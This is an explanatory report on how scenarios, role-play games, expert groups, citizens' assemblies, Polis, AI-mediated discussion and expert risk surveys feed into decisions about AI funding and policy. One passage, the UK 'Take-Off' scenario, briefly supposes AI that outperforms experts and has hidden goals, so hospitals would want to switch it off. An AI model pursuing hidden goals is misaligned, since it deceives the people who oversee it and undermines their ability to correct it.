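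The sorting is hard because of Collingridge's problem: nobody can be sure early on what an innovation will lead to. The chart also has a curve for the future people want but none for a future they dread, so the organisers have to bring in the risks separately.

### Building scenarios

A scenario is a coherent description of one possible future, which planners use to test choices rather than to make predictions. The UK's Government Office for Science, which advises ministers, wrote a set of AI scenarios in 2023 and rewrote them three years later. Its *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) explains the method.

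In 2023 the office's staff consulted more than 70 experts and picked five important uncertainties: how capable AI would become, who would have access to it, how safe it would be, how widely people would use it, and how governments would get along. For each they described two extreme but plausible outcomes, which gave 32 combinations. They checked every outcome against every other and threw out the combinations that made no sense, which left 13. Experts voted for the five most varied and informative, and the staff wrote a story for each. The 2026 edition treats the loss of jobs as a sixth uncertainty.

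A planner uses the scenarios by testing one policy against each in turn. In "Slow Burn", AI progress slows and public opposition discourages the use of AI in health care, so UKRI's diagnostic tools might sit unused unless the programme had also worked to build patients' trust. In "Take-Off", AI outperforms experts at nearly everything and has hidden goals. The directors would then want hospitals to be able to switch the tools off and still read scans. The scenarios leave out any action by the British government so that planners can add the policy they want to test.

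Scenarios depend heavily on which uncertainties the writers choose and how they connect them. The Government Office for Science acknowledges that its scenarios generally assume that more capable AI will be more widely used, although law, cost or distrust could keep very capable systems out of most workplaces. Scenarios also become outdated quickly. The office published its 2023 set in April 2025 and had replaced every scenario in it by June 2026.

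According to the foreword, departments across government have used the earlier set of scenarios to test policies, but the foreword doesn't name any policy that changed as a result. This is evidence that departments considered the scenarios, but it's unclear whether the scenarios had any influence.

### Playing out the decision

Unlike readers of a written scenario, participants in a role-play take the parts of key decision-makers and respond to one another. The best-known example for AI is Intelligence Rising, which researchers began developing in 2018. Shahar Avin, Ross Gruetzemacher and James Fox described it in *Exploring AI Futures Through Role Play* (2019), after 30 events. The game had no fixed structure at first, and an online version followed in 2020.

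In a role-playing game, teams act as governments and AI companies. Each turn, they decide what to develop, what to spend on safety, and whom to cooperate with or deceive. The facilitators decide the results and describe how the world has changed, and the next turn is set some years later. After the game, everyone discusses what happened and why. The designers hope that players will discover which decisions matter most and where research is missing.

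UKRI could run a much smaller game, with people playing hospital managers, patients and software firms. If a firm offered its tool free for two years and every hospital manager signed up before the trials had finished, the directors would have found a weakness in their plan that they might have missed by listing risks.

The players aren't the people they represent, though, and can gamble with a country's safety without facing the consequences. The facilitators' own beliefs about AI also determine what succeeds in the game. *Exploring Artificial Intelligence Futures* (Avin, 2024) adds that role-plays depend heavily on the participants' expertise, and that gaps in players' knowledge can derail them.

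In *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024), facilitators draw lessons from 43 games, including how destabilising AI races can be. But the game is meant to raise awareness of catastrophic risks as well as to explore possible futures. If a game designed to make people aware of a danger keeps producing it, that is weak evidence of how likely the danger is outside the game, so it's better to treat the result as a hypothesis.

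### The OECD's Expert Group on AI Futures

The OECD's Expert Group on AI Futures tried to turn imagined futures into advice for governments. Its role was that of an informal adviser, and it was to meet for 90 minutes every six to eight weeks (OECD, 2023). It started in July 2023 with 54 members from at least 21 countries, including staff from OpenAI, DeepMind and Meta and from civil society groups such as Access Now. Its leaders were the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell, Francesca Rossi of IBM and the German government official Michael Schönstein.

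According to the OECD (2023) summary of the first meeting, the group would collect possible benefits, risks and policies, decide which mattered most and build scenarios around them. It would then look for gaps in existing governance and make recommendations. Some members wanted to begin by developing policy recommendations, while others wanted to first settle which values the policies should serve.

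By September the OECD's staff had a list of 131 items: 21 benefits, 43 risks and 67 policies. They had drawn it up from research and earlier discussions, and members had commented on it. In a survey, members then gave each item two scores from 0 to 10:

- **Importance** combined the size of an item's effects with how probable they were.
- **Actionability** was how much a group of like-minded governments could do about the item, assuming that they had the political will.

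The staff plotted the scores against each other and calculated how much members disagreed about each item. Members warned that a low actionability score meant a problem was hard, not unimportant. Some suggested repeating the survey later to see whether anyone had changed their mind. In a Delphi study, by contrast, experts routinely see one another's reasons and then rate the items again.

To describe desirable and undesirable futures, the staff took the top fifth of items by importance and kept those in the top half of the actionability scale. The OECD summary lists six statements of each kind. Five of the six desirable statements are the reverse of an undesirable one, such as international cooperation on safety versus a race to the bottom, or widely shared benefits versus benefits for a select few. None of the desirable statements specifies what people should use AI for.

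The group used these futures in scenario exercises to find policies that would lead towards the good ones and away from the bad. By June 2024 it had more than 65 members and a final list of 21 benefits, 38 risks and 66 policy options, according to OECD records. The draft report cut each category to ten items and compared these priorities with what governments were already doing. The OECD published *Assessing potential future artificial intelligence risks, benefits and policy imperatives* in November 2024.

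OECD's *AI's potential futures* lists ten benefits of AI, ten risks and ten policies. The benefits include faster scientific progress, higher productivity and better health care, and the risks include sophisticated cyberattacks and concentrated power. The policies include clearer rules on liability, bans on some uses and more money for safety research. Only the tenth, on support for specific benefits such as health care, is mainly about getting something good out of AI. UKRI's directors would find plenty of advice on funding AI responsibly and much less on what to fund. A minister who could afford only three of the policies would still have to decide which three.

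The clearest sign that governments used the work is a meeting of the OECD's Global Strategy Group in October 2024, which Canada and Greece co-chaired. Schönstein told the experts that their scenarios had been "a key input", according to an OECD (2025) summary. The meeting's four scenarios differed in whether global governance makes AI safe and whether it gives everyone access to the benefits (OECD, 2024). In one scenario it does both, in another neither, and in the other two it achieves one at the expense of the other.

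In its account of the meeting, the OECD (2024) says the discussions helped shape its own direction on AI. So government representatives did consider the scenarios. But these accounts come from the organisation that ran the exercise, and they include no example of a government changing a decision because of it. The meeting also took place a month before the report appeared, so it isn't evidence of what effect the published lists of ten had.

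In March 2025 Schönstein proposed to the group four scenarios for how capable AI might become, ranging from a plateau to transformative advances. Several members objected that these differed mainly in how much AI could do, and left out who would control it and how governments would respond. Others replied that scenarios covering everything would be impossible to compare. The OECD (2025) summary reports one proposed solution, which was to describe the technology first and add its social setting later. Members also thought the proposed date, 2035, was too distant to be the only one.

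Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues (2026) present four scenarios for 2030 in *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030*. Their work contributed to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, according to the OECD's *Venture capital investments in artificial intelligence through 2025*. The group's ideas are easier to trace in other experts' documents than in a national budget or law.

### Whether to begin with hopes or harms

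The OECD group considered benefits and risks together and still produced mostly protective policies. After the survey, some members suggested that risks may have scored somewhat higher than benefits because people tend to favour what they already know, and "safety" is easy to grasp. They proposed writing a few visions of the future to help members think beyond familiar ideas.

Britain's 2023 AI scenarios deliberately included no largely benign future. The Government Office for Science's *AI 2030 Scenarios Report HTML (Annex C)* explains that most experts thought a good outcome would require government action, and the scenarios assumed none. The reasoning is sound, but it meant officials could use the scenarios to test whether a policy would limit the damage in a bad future, but not whether it would get in the way of a good one. To balance risks and opportunities, the 2026 edition adds "Augmented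 Growth", a scenario in which the economy booms and people keep control of most tasks.

It makes sense to begin with harms because some are irreversible, and because a group that has just described a future it loves may be reluctant to look for its faults. Hopes also tend to be vague, as the openness workshop showed. Nearly everyone can support shared prosperity, for example. But a group that begins with harms may define a good future as one in which those harms don't happen, which is roughly what the OECD's six statements do. That definition is no more useful than a risk catalogue for choosing between good projects.

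It therefore seems better for a funder with a broad purpose to begin with hopes. Participants could write down what they want before they see a risk catalogue, and the organisers could require outcomes that someone could check. The group would then ask how each outcome might go wrong and whom it might hurt. An agency responsible for preventing AI accidents should probably begin with risks instead. These judgements come from a handful of cases, none of them an experiment on whether picturing a future changes people's choices.

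Participants also need to consider futures between paradise and catastrophe. Avin warns that extreme visions draw attention away from them. A member of the OECD group asked for "mediocre futures", in which a few abilities improve dramatically and much else stays the same. In such a future, a hospital might have software that reads scans extremely well but still invents details in its letters to patients.

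### Choosing a rule for the decision

A group considering several possible futures needs a way to choose one plan for all of them. The Partnership on AI, a non-profit that brings companies and civil society together, looked for actions that would be worth taking whichever future occurred. Its *Planning for More Than One Future* describes a workshop on AI and work, held with the Windfall Trust in Washington in July 2026. The 46 participants came from AI laboratories, trade unions, civil society and international organisations.

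Participants considered two versions of 2030, based partly on the OECD's scenarios. In the "Slow" future, AI keeps improving but disrupts work gradually, through shorter hours and less stable earnings. In the "Fast" future, jobs disappear faster than new ones appear. Small groups revised a starter list of proposals with both futures in mind, then voted on the most promising. In the discussions about the United States, support grew for wider access to unemployment insurance and for taxing the wealth AI creates, though not for any particular tax. In the global discussions, participants favoured AI models trained on local data and protections for workers in public contracts.

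A plan that works in both futures is attractive, but looking for one favours modest measures. Many participants were uneasy that their proposals might be inadequate for the Fast future. They also disagreed about which measures would work in both. American participants generally put training first in either case, while those in the global discussions thought it mainly useful if change was slow and preferred public investment and social protection if it was fast.

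Some groups proposed triggers that would, for example, expand unemployment insurance automatically once conditions got bad enough. Others doubted that governments would agree to this before a crisis, since in the past they had acted only after one. The organisers planned one report on the scenarios, due that autumn, and another on the proposals after further consultation, so the votes recorded early support rather than final recommendations.

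Groups can also compare plans numerically. In an invented example, a funder has three possible budgets. The capability-led budget spends most on making AI more powerful, the safety-led budget spends most on safeguards, and the balanced budget divides the money more evenly. Participants score how well each budget would turn out in three futures, with higher scores being better.

| Budget | Safeguards hold | Safeguards fail | Slow progress | Maximum regret | Weighted average |
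|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Capability-led | 10 | 0 | 6 | 7 | 8.6 |
| Balanced | 8 | 5 | 5 | 2 | 7.4 |
| Safety-led | 5 | 7 | 4 | 5 | 5.1 |

Regret is the difference between a budget's score and the best score available in the same future. If safeguards fail, the safety-led budget has the best score, 7, and the capability-led budget scores 0, so the capability-led budget has a regret of 7. It is the best choice in the other two futures and has no regret there, so its maximum regret is 7. The balanced budget has regrets of 2, 2 and 1, for a maximum of 2, and the safety-led budget has regrets of 5, 0 and 2, for a maximum of 5. A group that wants the smallest maximum regret chooses the balanced budget.

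Now suppose the participants think that safeguards will probably hold. They give that future a weight of 0.8 and the other two 0.1 each. The capability-led budget then averages 0.8 × 10 + 0.1 × 0 + 0.1 × 6 = 8.6, ahead of 7.4 for the balanced budget and 5.1 for the safety-led one. A different budget now has the highest average, even though the participants haven't changed their minds about how any budget would turn out in any future.

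The weighted average is only as reliable as its weights. If slow progress keeps its weight of 0.1, the capability-led budget scores best until the chance that safeguards fail reaches about 27 per cent, and the safety-led budget scores best above about 56 per cent. The Government Office for Science gives no likelihoods for its scenarios, so a department that wanted an average would have to find weights elsewhere. In 2024, the OECD's foresight staff set out to get such estimates by asking AI experts and people with a good forecasting record for the probabilities of the benefits and risks that the expert group had identified.

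Averages also depend on the score given to the worst outcome. A score of 0 may be far too high for a future in which safeguards fail and many people die. If the participants gave the capability-led budget a score below −12 in that future, its average would fall below the balanced budget's, even with the original weights.

Minimising regret doesn't require probabilities, but it gives an unlikely future as much weight as a likely one. Oddly, adding an option that nobody would choose can also change which option wins. Suppose a fourth budget spends almost everything on safety and scores 1, 12 and 1. Its maximum regret is 9, so nobody would choose it. But its score of 12 when safeguards fail raises the balanced budget's maximum regret to 7. The safety-led budget now wins because its maximum regret stays at 5.

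Deliberators therefore have to choose a decision rule as well as describe futures and score plans. A funder that makes many small grants can go by averages, since its successes will make up for its failures. When a decision could do irreversible harm, it is better to limit the worst regret, or to rule out any plan that does too badly in any one future. The participants should choose the rule before they see the totals, so that whoever does the arithmetic can't pick the one that favours the budget they already wanted.

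## How citizens' assemblies and online discussions are run

Choosing the decision rule before anyone sees the totals removes one way to rig a result. The organiser of a citizens' assembly still has many others, because they write the question, draw the members, pick the speakers and run the votes. DemocracyNext, a non-profit founded by people who developed the OECD's toolbox on deliberation, publishes advice on each step. The principles in its *Before the Assembly* come from practitioners and an analysis of nearly 300 assemblies, not from experiments, but they still help identify where an organiser could tilt the outcome, deliberately or not.

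One example is an assembly on AI held in French-speaking Switzerland in November 2025, where forty residents met for four days over two weekends. The AI Center at EPFL, the federal technical university in Lausanne, organised it with the University of Geneva. Demoscan, a Swiss association specialising in assemblies chosen by lot, designed and ran the process. EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026) reports the residents' proposals and a survey of 734 residents.

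### The question and the promise

DemocracyNext says the question should be neutral and in plain language, and the sponsor should publicly promise to respond to the recommendations or act on them. A separate organisation should run the assembly and have the final say on how it is run. Securing the promise and designing the assembly usually takes at least two months, and choosing members by lottery can take two more. Costs range from $47,500 for a small local assembly in Brazil to several million euros for a large national one in France.

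A question can bias the result by taking something for granted. In November 2023 the metropolitan authority of Montpellier, in southern France, asked 40 citizens which artificial intelligence should serve residents and the area, according to La Tribune's *Ce que préconise la convention citoyenne sur les usages de l’IA* (2024). That wording assumes that people want AI, as does a question about how the NHS should use it. The citizens still set limits, including that a human must always make the final decision.

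The Swiss organisers gave their members a much wider brief, asking for their concerns, their expectations and proposals for politicians and society. Members could choose their own issues, but no public authority had asked for their advice or promised to answer it. In Montpellier, the authority was preparing a strategy for AI and data, so members knew where their advice would go. DemocracyNext considers this kind of commitment the main reason people agree to take part, so an assembly without one may lose people who doubt that anybody will listen.

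### Drawing the members by lot

The Swiss organisers wrote to 7,000 people, whose addresses the Federal Statistical Office had drawn at random, asking them to fill in a questionnaire about AI and say whether they would join the assembly. Of the 734 who answered, 177 were interested and free on all four days, or about 2.5 per cent of the 7,000.

The organisers then held a weighted lottery. They set targets for traits such as age, sex, education and political position, and adjusted each volunteer's chance of selection so that the group would come as close as possible to all the targets. When somebody dropped out, the organisers drew a replacement the same way.

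| | Answered the survey (734) | Volunteered (177) | Took part (40) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| University-level education | 44.0% | 49.2% | 37.5% |
| On the political right (8–10 on a scale of 0–10) | 11.2% | 6.8% | 8.1% |
| Living in the canton of Vaud | 17.3% | 26.6% | 22.5% |

EPFL is in Vaud, so people who lived nearby were probably more willing to give up two weekends. The lottery removed the surplus of graduates but only partly made up for the shortage of people on the right. Three of the 37 members who stated a political position were on the right, one fewer than a group that matched the survey would have had.

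The survey respondents are a doubtful standard for comparison, since nine in ten people didn't reply. EPFL AI Center suggests that the technical subject put off people who felt they knew too little about AI. The questionnaire also asked how people felt about AI (37 per cent were positive and 31 per cent negative), but the organisers didn't use those answers to balance the assembly. If enthusiasts were more willing to spend four days on the subject, the lottery would not have corrected for this. DemocracyNext allows organisers to balance a group by attitude in some cases, and doing so seems appropriate for a divisive technology.

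An organiser can bias the selection before the draw. Voter lists leave out residents who haven't registered or can't vote. An invitation letter about innovation will appeal to different people from one about surveillance. If the organiser pays nothing, people who can't afford childcare or an unpaid weekend will stay away, so DemocracyNext recommends paying for both childcare and members' time. It also advises sending extra letters to areas where few people respond, but warns against inviting anyone outside the lottery, because those members might feel they were there only to represent a group.

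### Evidence and discussion

Most members of an assembly know little about the subject when they arrive, so whoever chooses the speakers has a lot of power. DemocracyNext recommends giving that job to a panel of experts who disagree with one another, and publishing their names. The panel writes a briefing of 50 to 200 pages and finds speakers, who should all get the same amount of time. Assembly members should also be able to invite speakers of their own.

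In Switzerland, the main expert was Marcel Salathé, co-director of the centre that organised the assembly. He introduced AI on the first day and spoke again on the second, when Olga Baranova of the association CH++ also gave evidence. Two members of the national parliament, one from the Centre party and one from the Greens, discussed regulation, data security and digital sovereignty. Neither belonged to the Swiss People's Party, the largest in parliament.

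One of the assembly's proposals asks for lasting public funding for AI research and names EPFL as an example of a recipient. This looks bad because the lead expert had a stake in the research budget, but it doesn't prove that the lectures led to the proposal. Members may have wanted to fund universities anyway. In the survey before the assembly, 57 per cent of respondents had high trust in universities and research institutes to develop AI responsibly, compared with 10 per cent for technology companies. A lead expert without a stake in the budget would have removed the doubt.

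The 39 members who filled in a questionnaire at the end rated EPFL's neutrality at 9.8 out of 11. Although members can tell when a speaker is pushing them, they can't easily judge what other speakers would have added. The respondents also reported a more favourable view of AI than before. Learning about a subject may have that effect whoever teaches it. Many deliberative polls have a comparison group, but there was none here, so it's impossible to separate the effect of learning from the effect of these particular speakers.

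Most of the discussion took place in small groups. The members first agreed on rules, such as listening actively and sharing speaking time. On the second day, they did an exercise meant to make them aware that some people tend to talk more than others. This responds to the inequality that Lynn Sanders described, though awareness alone may not change who gets listened to. Facilitators can reduce the imbalance by inviting quiet members to speak, but their choices about whom to call on and which remarks to write down can also make it worse, or steer a group without anyone noticing.

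### From issues to proposals

On the second day, the Swiss groups wrote down the issues they considered most important, and a preference vote followed. By the evening they had eight clusters of issues. The next day they argued over which mattered most, merged some, dropped one as a separate theme and ended up with five: the role of the state, access and education, work, the traceability of what AI produces, and responsible practices. Five groups each took one issue and wrote objectives for it. On the last day they turned the objectives into proposals, some for society and some for policymakers, which the whole assembly debated and edited on a large screen.

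On the fourth issue, the wording became more specific at each step. Members wanted to "distinguish what comes from humans from what comes from AI", and their first objective was "Label human creation." For society, they proposed a label, possibly named "Swiss valid", that would include proof of human creation and a tamper-proof digital signature. For policymakers, they proposed "Federal recognition of the label", with financial and other support for spreading it in Switzerland and abroad.

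This proposal is specific enough for an official to estimate its cost. A pollster would not have predicted it from the survey, in which 90 per cent wanted AI systems to tell users that they are dealing with a machine, whereas the assembly chose to mark human work. The proposal doesn't solve the hard problem of establishing whether the signer wrote a file or had a chatbot write it, because a digital signature can show only who signed the file and that nobody has altered it since.

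The EPFL AI Center counts 20 proposals, though its English translation lists 19. They include a federal office for AI, a levy on providers whose AI causes lasting job losses, more money for sports clubs and theatre, and a task force on cybercrime. Members didn't have to fit them into a budget or rank them across issues. If UKRI's directors wanted help dividing money, they would need to give their group a fixed sum and make it choose.

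Whoever groups the ideas can also tilt the result, since a demand can disappear when someone merges it into a milder one. If an assembly is limited to five issues with a couple of proposals each, every issue gets about the same space, even if most members care far more about one of them. DemocracyNext's *During the Assembly* recommends several rounds of drafting, with members always controlling the final wording. It also suggests showing drafts to the sponsor, so that officials can ask what an unclear passage means. That makes the text more usable, but it gives officials a chance to talk members out of something inconvenient, so it's safer if the organisers publish the drafts and the comments.

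### The vote and the sponsor's reply

In DemocracyNext's procedure, members vote on each recommendation, which needs 75 to 80 per cent support to go into the report. In an assembly of 40, 11 opponents can block a recommendation at the 75 per cent threshold, and nine can at 80 per cent. A high threshold stops a narrow majority from speaking for everyone, but it favours bland proposals and helps a sponsor who would prefer no change. DemocracyNext considers a show of hands good enough. On a heated subject a secret ballot seems better, because members have spent days getting to know one another and may not want to be the only person voting against a friend's idea.

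The Swiss assembly settled disagreements over the proposals by vote, but the final report gives no tallies, so outsiders can't tell whether the levy on AI providers passed with 39 votes or with 21.

DemocracyNext's *After the Assembly* says that after the vote, the sponsor should publish which recommendations it will carry out and which it won't, with reasons for each. A progress report should follow after three months, and then another every six months. In Montpellier, the councillor responsible for digital policy promised to answer the members' opinion point by point. The European Commission promised less. When about 150 randomly selected EU citizens gave it 23 recommendations on democracy, technology and related subjects, it said that they would inform its work, according to The Brussels Times' *EU citizens demand tougher safeguards for democracy*. A sponsor that promises only this can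 adopt the recommendations it already liked and never explain what happened to the rest.

The Swiss report came out in February 2026. On the project's web page, EPFL AI Center's *Citizen's Assembly on AI*, the organisers call the report a "compass" for policymakers and civil society. The page lists no reply from any authority. In EPFL AI Center's *AI, good servant, bad master*, Salathé hopes to extend the process to all of Switzerland's language regions.

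Switzerland had no general law on AI when Swissinfo's *L'intelligence artificielle chamboule notre quotidien* appeared in 2026, but the Federal Office of Justice was due to draft one by the end of that year to implement the Council of Europe's convention on AI. Some of the draft's provisions may well resemble what the assembly asked for, but this would be weak evidence that the assembly influenced them, because Switzerland signed the convention in March 2025, eight months before the assembly met.

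### Polis and the search for agreement

An assembly takes months to prepare and usually has room for fewer than 200 people. Polis, an open-source web tool begun in 2012, can collect opinions from thousands. Taiwan's government has used it on questions such as the regulation of Uber. The organiser posts a prompt, and participants reply with short statements. They also vote agree, disagree or pass on other people's statements, one at a time.

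*Polis* (Small, Bjorkegren and colleagues, 2021) explains how the Polis software finds groups of like-minded voters. The software records each vote on a statement as +1 for agree, −1 for disagree or 0 for pass. Nobody sees every statement, so it fills each gap with the average vote on that statement, and it leaves out anyone who has voted fewer than seven times. It then places participants on a two-dimensional map, where people who vote alike sit close together, and divides them into two to five groups, choosing the number that separates them most clearly. The groups come entirely from the votes, so participants don't have to give their age or party.

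Polis next ranks the statements by how far all the groups agree with them. For each group it calculates

(agreements + 1) / (votes + 2)

and multiplies the results together. The added 1 and 2 keep a handful of votes from producing an extreme score, and give a group that hasn't voted yet a neutral value of one half.

Suppose that 100 people discuss AI in hospitals and Polis finds a group of 80 and a group of 20. Everyone votes on two invented statements:

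| Statement | Agree, of 80 | Agree, of 20 | Overall support | Polis score |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Hospitals should adopt AI diagnosis as fast as they can | 78 | 4 | 82% | 0.22 |
| Hospitals should first test AI tools on local patients | 56 | 14 | 70% | 0.47 |

The first statement scores 79/82 × 5/22, or about 0.22, and the second scores 57/82 × 15/22, or about 0.47. The second ranks higher, even though the first has more supporters, because the smaller group mostly rejects the first. The Computational Democracy Project, the non-profit behind Polis, explains in *Group Informed Consensus* that it designed the measure this way to prevent a tyranny of the majority. Even one small group can keep a statement from scoring well if its members unite against it.

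The score depends heavily on how the software groups participants, as The Computational Democracy Project acknowledges. If the software had found two groups of 50, each with 41 supporters of fast adoption, that statement would have scored 0.65 with the same votes. With two groups, a statement that nobody has voted on scores 0.25, slightly above the actual score of the fast-adoption statement, which 82 people support. Readers of a ranking therefore need the number of votes as well as the score.

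In *The Structure of Bridging*, Blair, de Raaij and colleagues (2026) object to relying on a single division into groups. They also show that multiplying the groups' approval rates can give lopsided support a higher score. For example, suppose 60 people approve a statement across two groups of 70 and 30. If 60 per cent of each group approve, the product is 0.36 (without the added 1 and 2). If all 30 people in the smaller group approve but only 30 in the larger group do, the product rises to 0.43, although most of the larger group doesn't approve. Remesh, a similar platform, uses the lowest approval rate in any group, so it gives the even split a higher score.

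To score a statement, Blair and colleagues propose dividing the participants repeatedly, each time by whether they approve some other statement, and averaging the results. In one version, a statement scores well when many pairs of its supporters disagree about most other statements. The researchers tested their measures on data from French presidential elections and from Polis, and found them much less sensitive to missing votes than the method Polis uses. This matters because on a busy site most people vote on only a small share of the statements.

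A Polis organiser writes the prompt, can add the first statements to set the tone, and can require a moderator to approve each new one. A moderator who rejects statements as off-topic can remove a whole point of view from the results. The organiser also decides where to advertise the discussion. Polis doesn't select participants by lot, so if a trade union sends the link to its members or a software firm sends it to its staff, they may form a separate group and lower the score of any statement they dislike.

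Polis also lacks much of what makes an assembly deliberative. Participants see one another's positions but get no balanced briefing and don't have to give reasons. Broad agreement on Polis can therefore rest on a mistake that nobody corrected. Small and colleagues describe its output as a map to feed into later steps, which seems the right use. UKRI could run it first to find out what people disagree about, then ask an assembly to deliberate on those points.

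### AI facilitators, summaries and stand-ins

The Swiss members chose to deliberate without AI. Enríquez, Pei and Pentland (2026), in *Position*, argue that AI could make discussion affordable for tens of thousands of people, because each extra participant adds only the cost of computing time. They want AI to prompt people to reflect before they post, summarise what thousands have written, and keep exchanges civil. They would not let it make judgements on people's behalf. The paper reports no trial of its own.

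The earlier experiments that these researchers and others cite measured fairly narrow things. In a 2023 study, AI suggestions during online chats improved how people felt about political conversations but didn't change their views on policy. In 2024, participants often preferred group statements written by an AI system called the Habermas Machine to those written by human mediators. The comparison with human mediators is useful, but a majority may prefer a summary that leaves out the minority's views. Enríquez and colleagues warn that AI summaries often under-represent those views. An organiser could test for this by asking the people who disagreed whether they recognise their own arguments in the summary.

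In *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* (2026), Anthis, Burke and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, built agents that each interview a person and then argue for that person's views in a discussion with other agents. Another AI drafts the policy after each round.

The researchers first ran 1,000 discussions on how to govern swarms of AI agents. The participants were themselves AI agents, playing invented people (personas) whose life stories a language model had written. Every discussion ended at the earliest possible round because the participants already agreed. To force some disagreement, the researchers had them divide a budget among four priorities. On the topic of AI and privacy, the priorities were consent, limits on government surveillance, collecting less data, and personal ownership of data.

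In 5,947 of these budget discussions, the researchers varied the agents' instructions and measured how close the final budget came to what each persona wanted. For example, if a persona wanted shares of 40, 30, 20 and 10 per cent and the group settled on 25 for each, the two budgets overlapped by 80 per cent. Agents had more influence when their personas told them to write longer messages, cooperate less or ask for specific numbers. They also had more influence when they spoke later or ran on Claude Opus 5 instead of one of the other four models. Telling an agent to argue more logically made no significant difference. A person could gain influence over public money by having a pushier agent or a better model, which is the kind of inequality that drawing lots and sharing speaking time are meant to reduce.

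The researchers then recruited 746 human participants, each of whom tried three ways of setting a budget. In one, the person joined the discussion directly. In another, an agent interviewed the person and took part in their place. In the third, a single AI interviewed the person and wrote the budget without any discussion. Most people preferred to take part themselves, and they also changed their views more when they did. The agents closed 68 per cent of the gap in satisfaction between the single AI and direct participation, and 82 per cent of the gap in perceived fairness.

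But in the "direct" discussion, each person talked with four AI agents playing other people. Nobody in the study discussed the budget with another human, so the results don't show how the agents compare with a citizens' assembly, or even with a discussion among five strangers. Anthis and colleagues recommend using the agents to amplify human input, not to replace it.

An agent that has interviewed somebody at least represents a person who can read the result and object, whereas a persona represents no real person. Its opinions come from a language model, and earlier research has found that agents with assigned political positions drift towards the model's default views during a debate. Even a perfect simulation would only predict what the public might say. It would not amount to public consent, because nobody affected by the decision would have taken part, heard the other side or had the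 chance to refuse, so a minister could not defend the decision by telling taxpayers that people like them had debated it.

Organisers could still rehearse with personas, for example to check whether a question is ambiguous or a briefing leaves something out. Personas would be less useful for predicting where 40 residents will disagree, given how quickly the personas' agents agreed about AI swarms.

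## What surveys of experts and the public can tell decision-makers

Surveys are much quicker than assemblies, so UKRI's directors could read several before drafting a call for proposals. Researchers have asked experts how much harm AI might do, and companies and non-profits have asked the public what they want from AI and what worries them. To use the answers, the directors would need to know who gave them and how the surveyors worded the questions.

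### How researchers build a risk catalogue

Experts need a list of AI risks before they can rate them. Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2024), in *The AI Risk Repository*, compiled the MIT repository from existing classifications of risks. Their April 2024 search and its follow-up produced 17,288 records. They checked 7,945 of these, using software that learned from their early choices which records looked relevant, and stopped when more checking seemed unlikely to find anything useful. They read 91 documents in full and kept 43. Experts later suggested many more documents, of which 31 qualified, bringing the total to 74.

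The researchers copied out all 1,725 categories and subcategories of risk in these documents. They then tried to sort the risks into an existing classification, changing its categories wherever the risks didn't fit. The final version had 24 groups in seven domains, such as misinformation and malicious use, and the researchers could place 87 per cent of the risks in it. Most of the rest were too vague or didn't meet the team's definition of a risk. One document, for example, listed "Governance - Regulation" without explaining how regulation was a risk.

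The 1,725 entries in the MIT AI Risk Repository include repeats of the same risk. If ten documents list loss of privacy, the repository has at least ten entries for it. According to its *Repository Update* (2025), the repository grew from about 770 entries in August 2024 to more than 1,700 in December 2025. The team added 31 documents in that time, so the growth is weak evidence that AI had become more dangerous.

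Funders can use the repository to check for risks they have missed. The average document covers only eight of the 24 groups of risks, so anyone working from a single document will probably miss most of the groups. UKRI's advisory group feared untested tools but might not have thought of two other risks the repository covers: software that works less well for some ethnic groups, and doctors who stop checking the software's output. But the researchers left out classifications limited to one sector, so the directors would also need a specialist list for medicine.

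The researchers didn't record how likely or severe the risks are, so their mapping can't support their claim that it reveals "safe harbors" for innovation, where the risks are well understood and manageable. The directors also can't treat the number of entries as a measure of danger, because it only reflects what authors chose to write about.

### What 272 experts believe about 24 risks

The Delphi method collects the judgement of a group of experts without bringing them together. Each expert answers a questionnaire anonymously and gives reasons. The organisers then show everyone the spread of answers and the reasons behind them, and the experts answer again. Because nobody knows who said what, an expert's reputation has less influence and people can change their minds without embarrassment. Exchanging reasons also helps to separate real disagreements from misunderstandings. The method is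 a form of deliberation, though the experts take part in writing and cannot question each other directly.

Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, used this method to rate the repository's 24 groups of risk. They recruited 272 experts from 37 countries for three rounds between September and November 2025, and 214 completed all three. Experts rated only the risks they knew about, so each risk had between 34 and 163 raters.

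For each risk, each expert divided 100 points among five levels of harm over the next five years: negligible, minor, substantial, severe and catastrophic. Substantial harm meant, for example, up to 99 casualties or a loss of $1 million to $100 million. Severe harm meant up to a million deaths or a loss of $100 million to $10 billion. Catastrophic harm meant more than a million deaths, a loss of more than $100 billion, or similarly large damage to something without a price, such as democracy or privacy.

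The levels are numbered from 1 to 5, so the points also give an average severity. Two experts can have the same average and still disagree about the chance of catastrophe. If one divides the points 5, 15, 25, 35 and 20, and another divides them 0, 10, 40, 40 and 10, both averages are 3.5, but the first expert puts the chance of catastrophe at 20 per cent and the second puts it at 10 per cent.

The experts did this for two scenarios. In "business as usual", governments and organisations add no new safeguards against AI risks. In "pragmatic mitigations", they make cost-effective efforts to reduce them. These were the five gravest risks under business as usual, with 95 per cent confidence intervals in brackets:

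| Risk | Average severity | Chance of catastrophe, business as usual | Chance with pragmatic mitigations |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Dangerous AI capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% (16.9–26.4) | 12% |
| Competitive dynamics (racing) | 3.49 | 16.6% (12.0–21.6) | 7% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% (15.1–27.5) | 12% |
| Concentration of power | 3.47 | 18.0% (12.1–24.8) | 11% |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% (8.9–18.1) | 5–10% |

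Under business as usual, the experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe by late 2030. With mitigation, none fell below 5 per cent, and five stayed above 10 per cent: dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, environmental harm, inequality and unemployment, and concentration of power. The intervals for these five overlap so much that their order means little.

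The difference between the last two columns is a weak guide to where safeguards would help most. The figure for racing between developers drops by about ten points, for instance, and the figure for concentration of power by seven. But Saeri and colleagues left "pragmatic mitigations" vague on purpose, so each expert may have imagined different policies. Risks that start high also have further to fall. The researchers didn't ask which safeguards would work or what they would cost, which a funder would need to know before paying for any.

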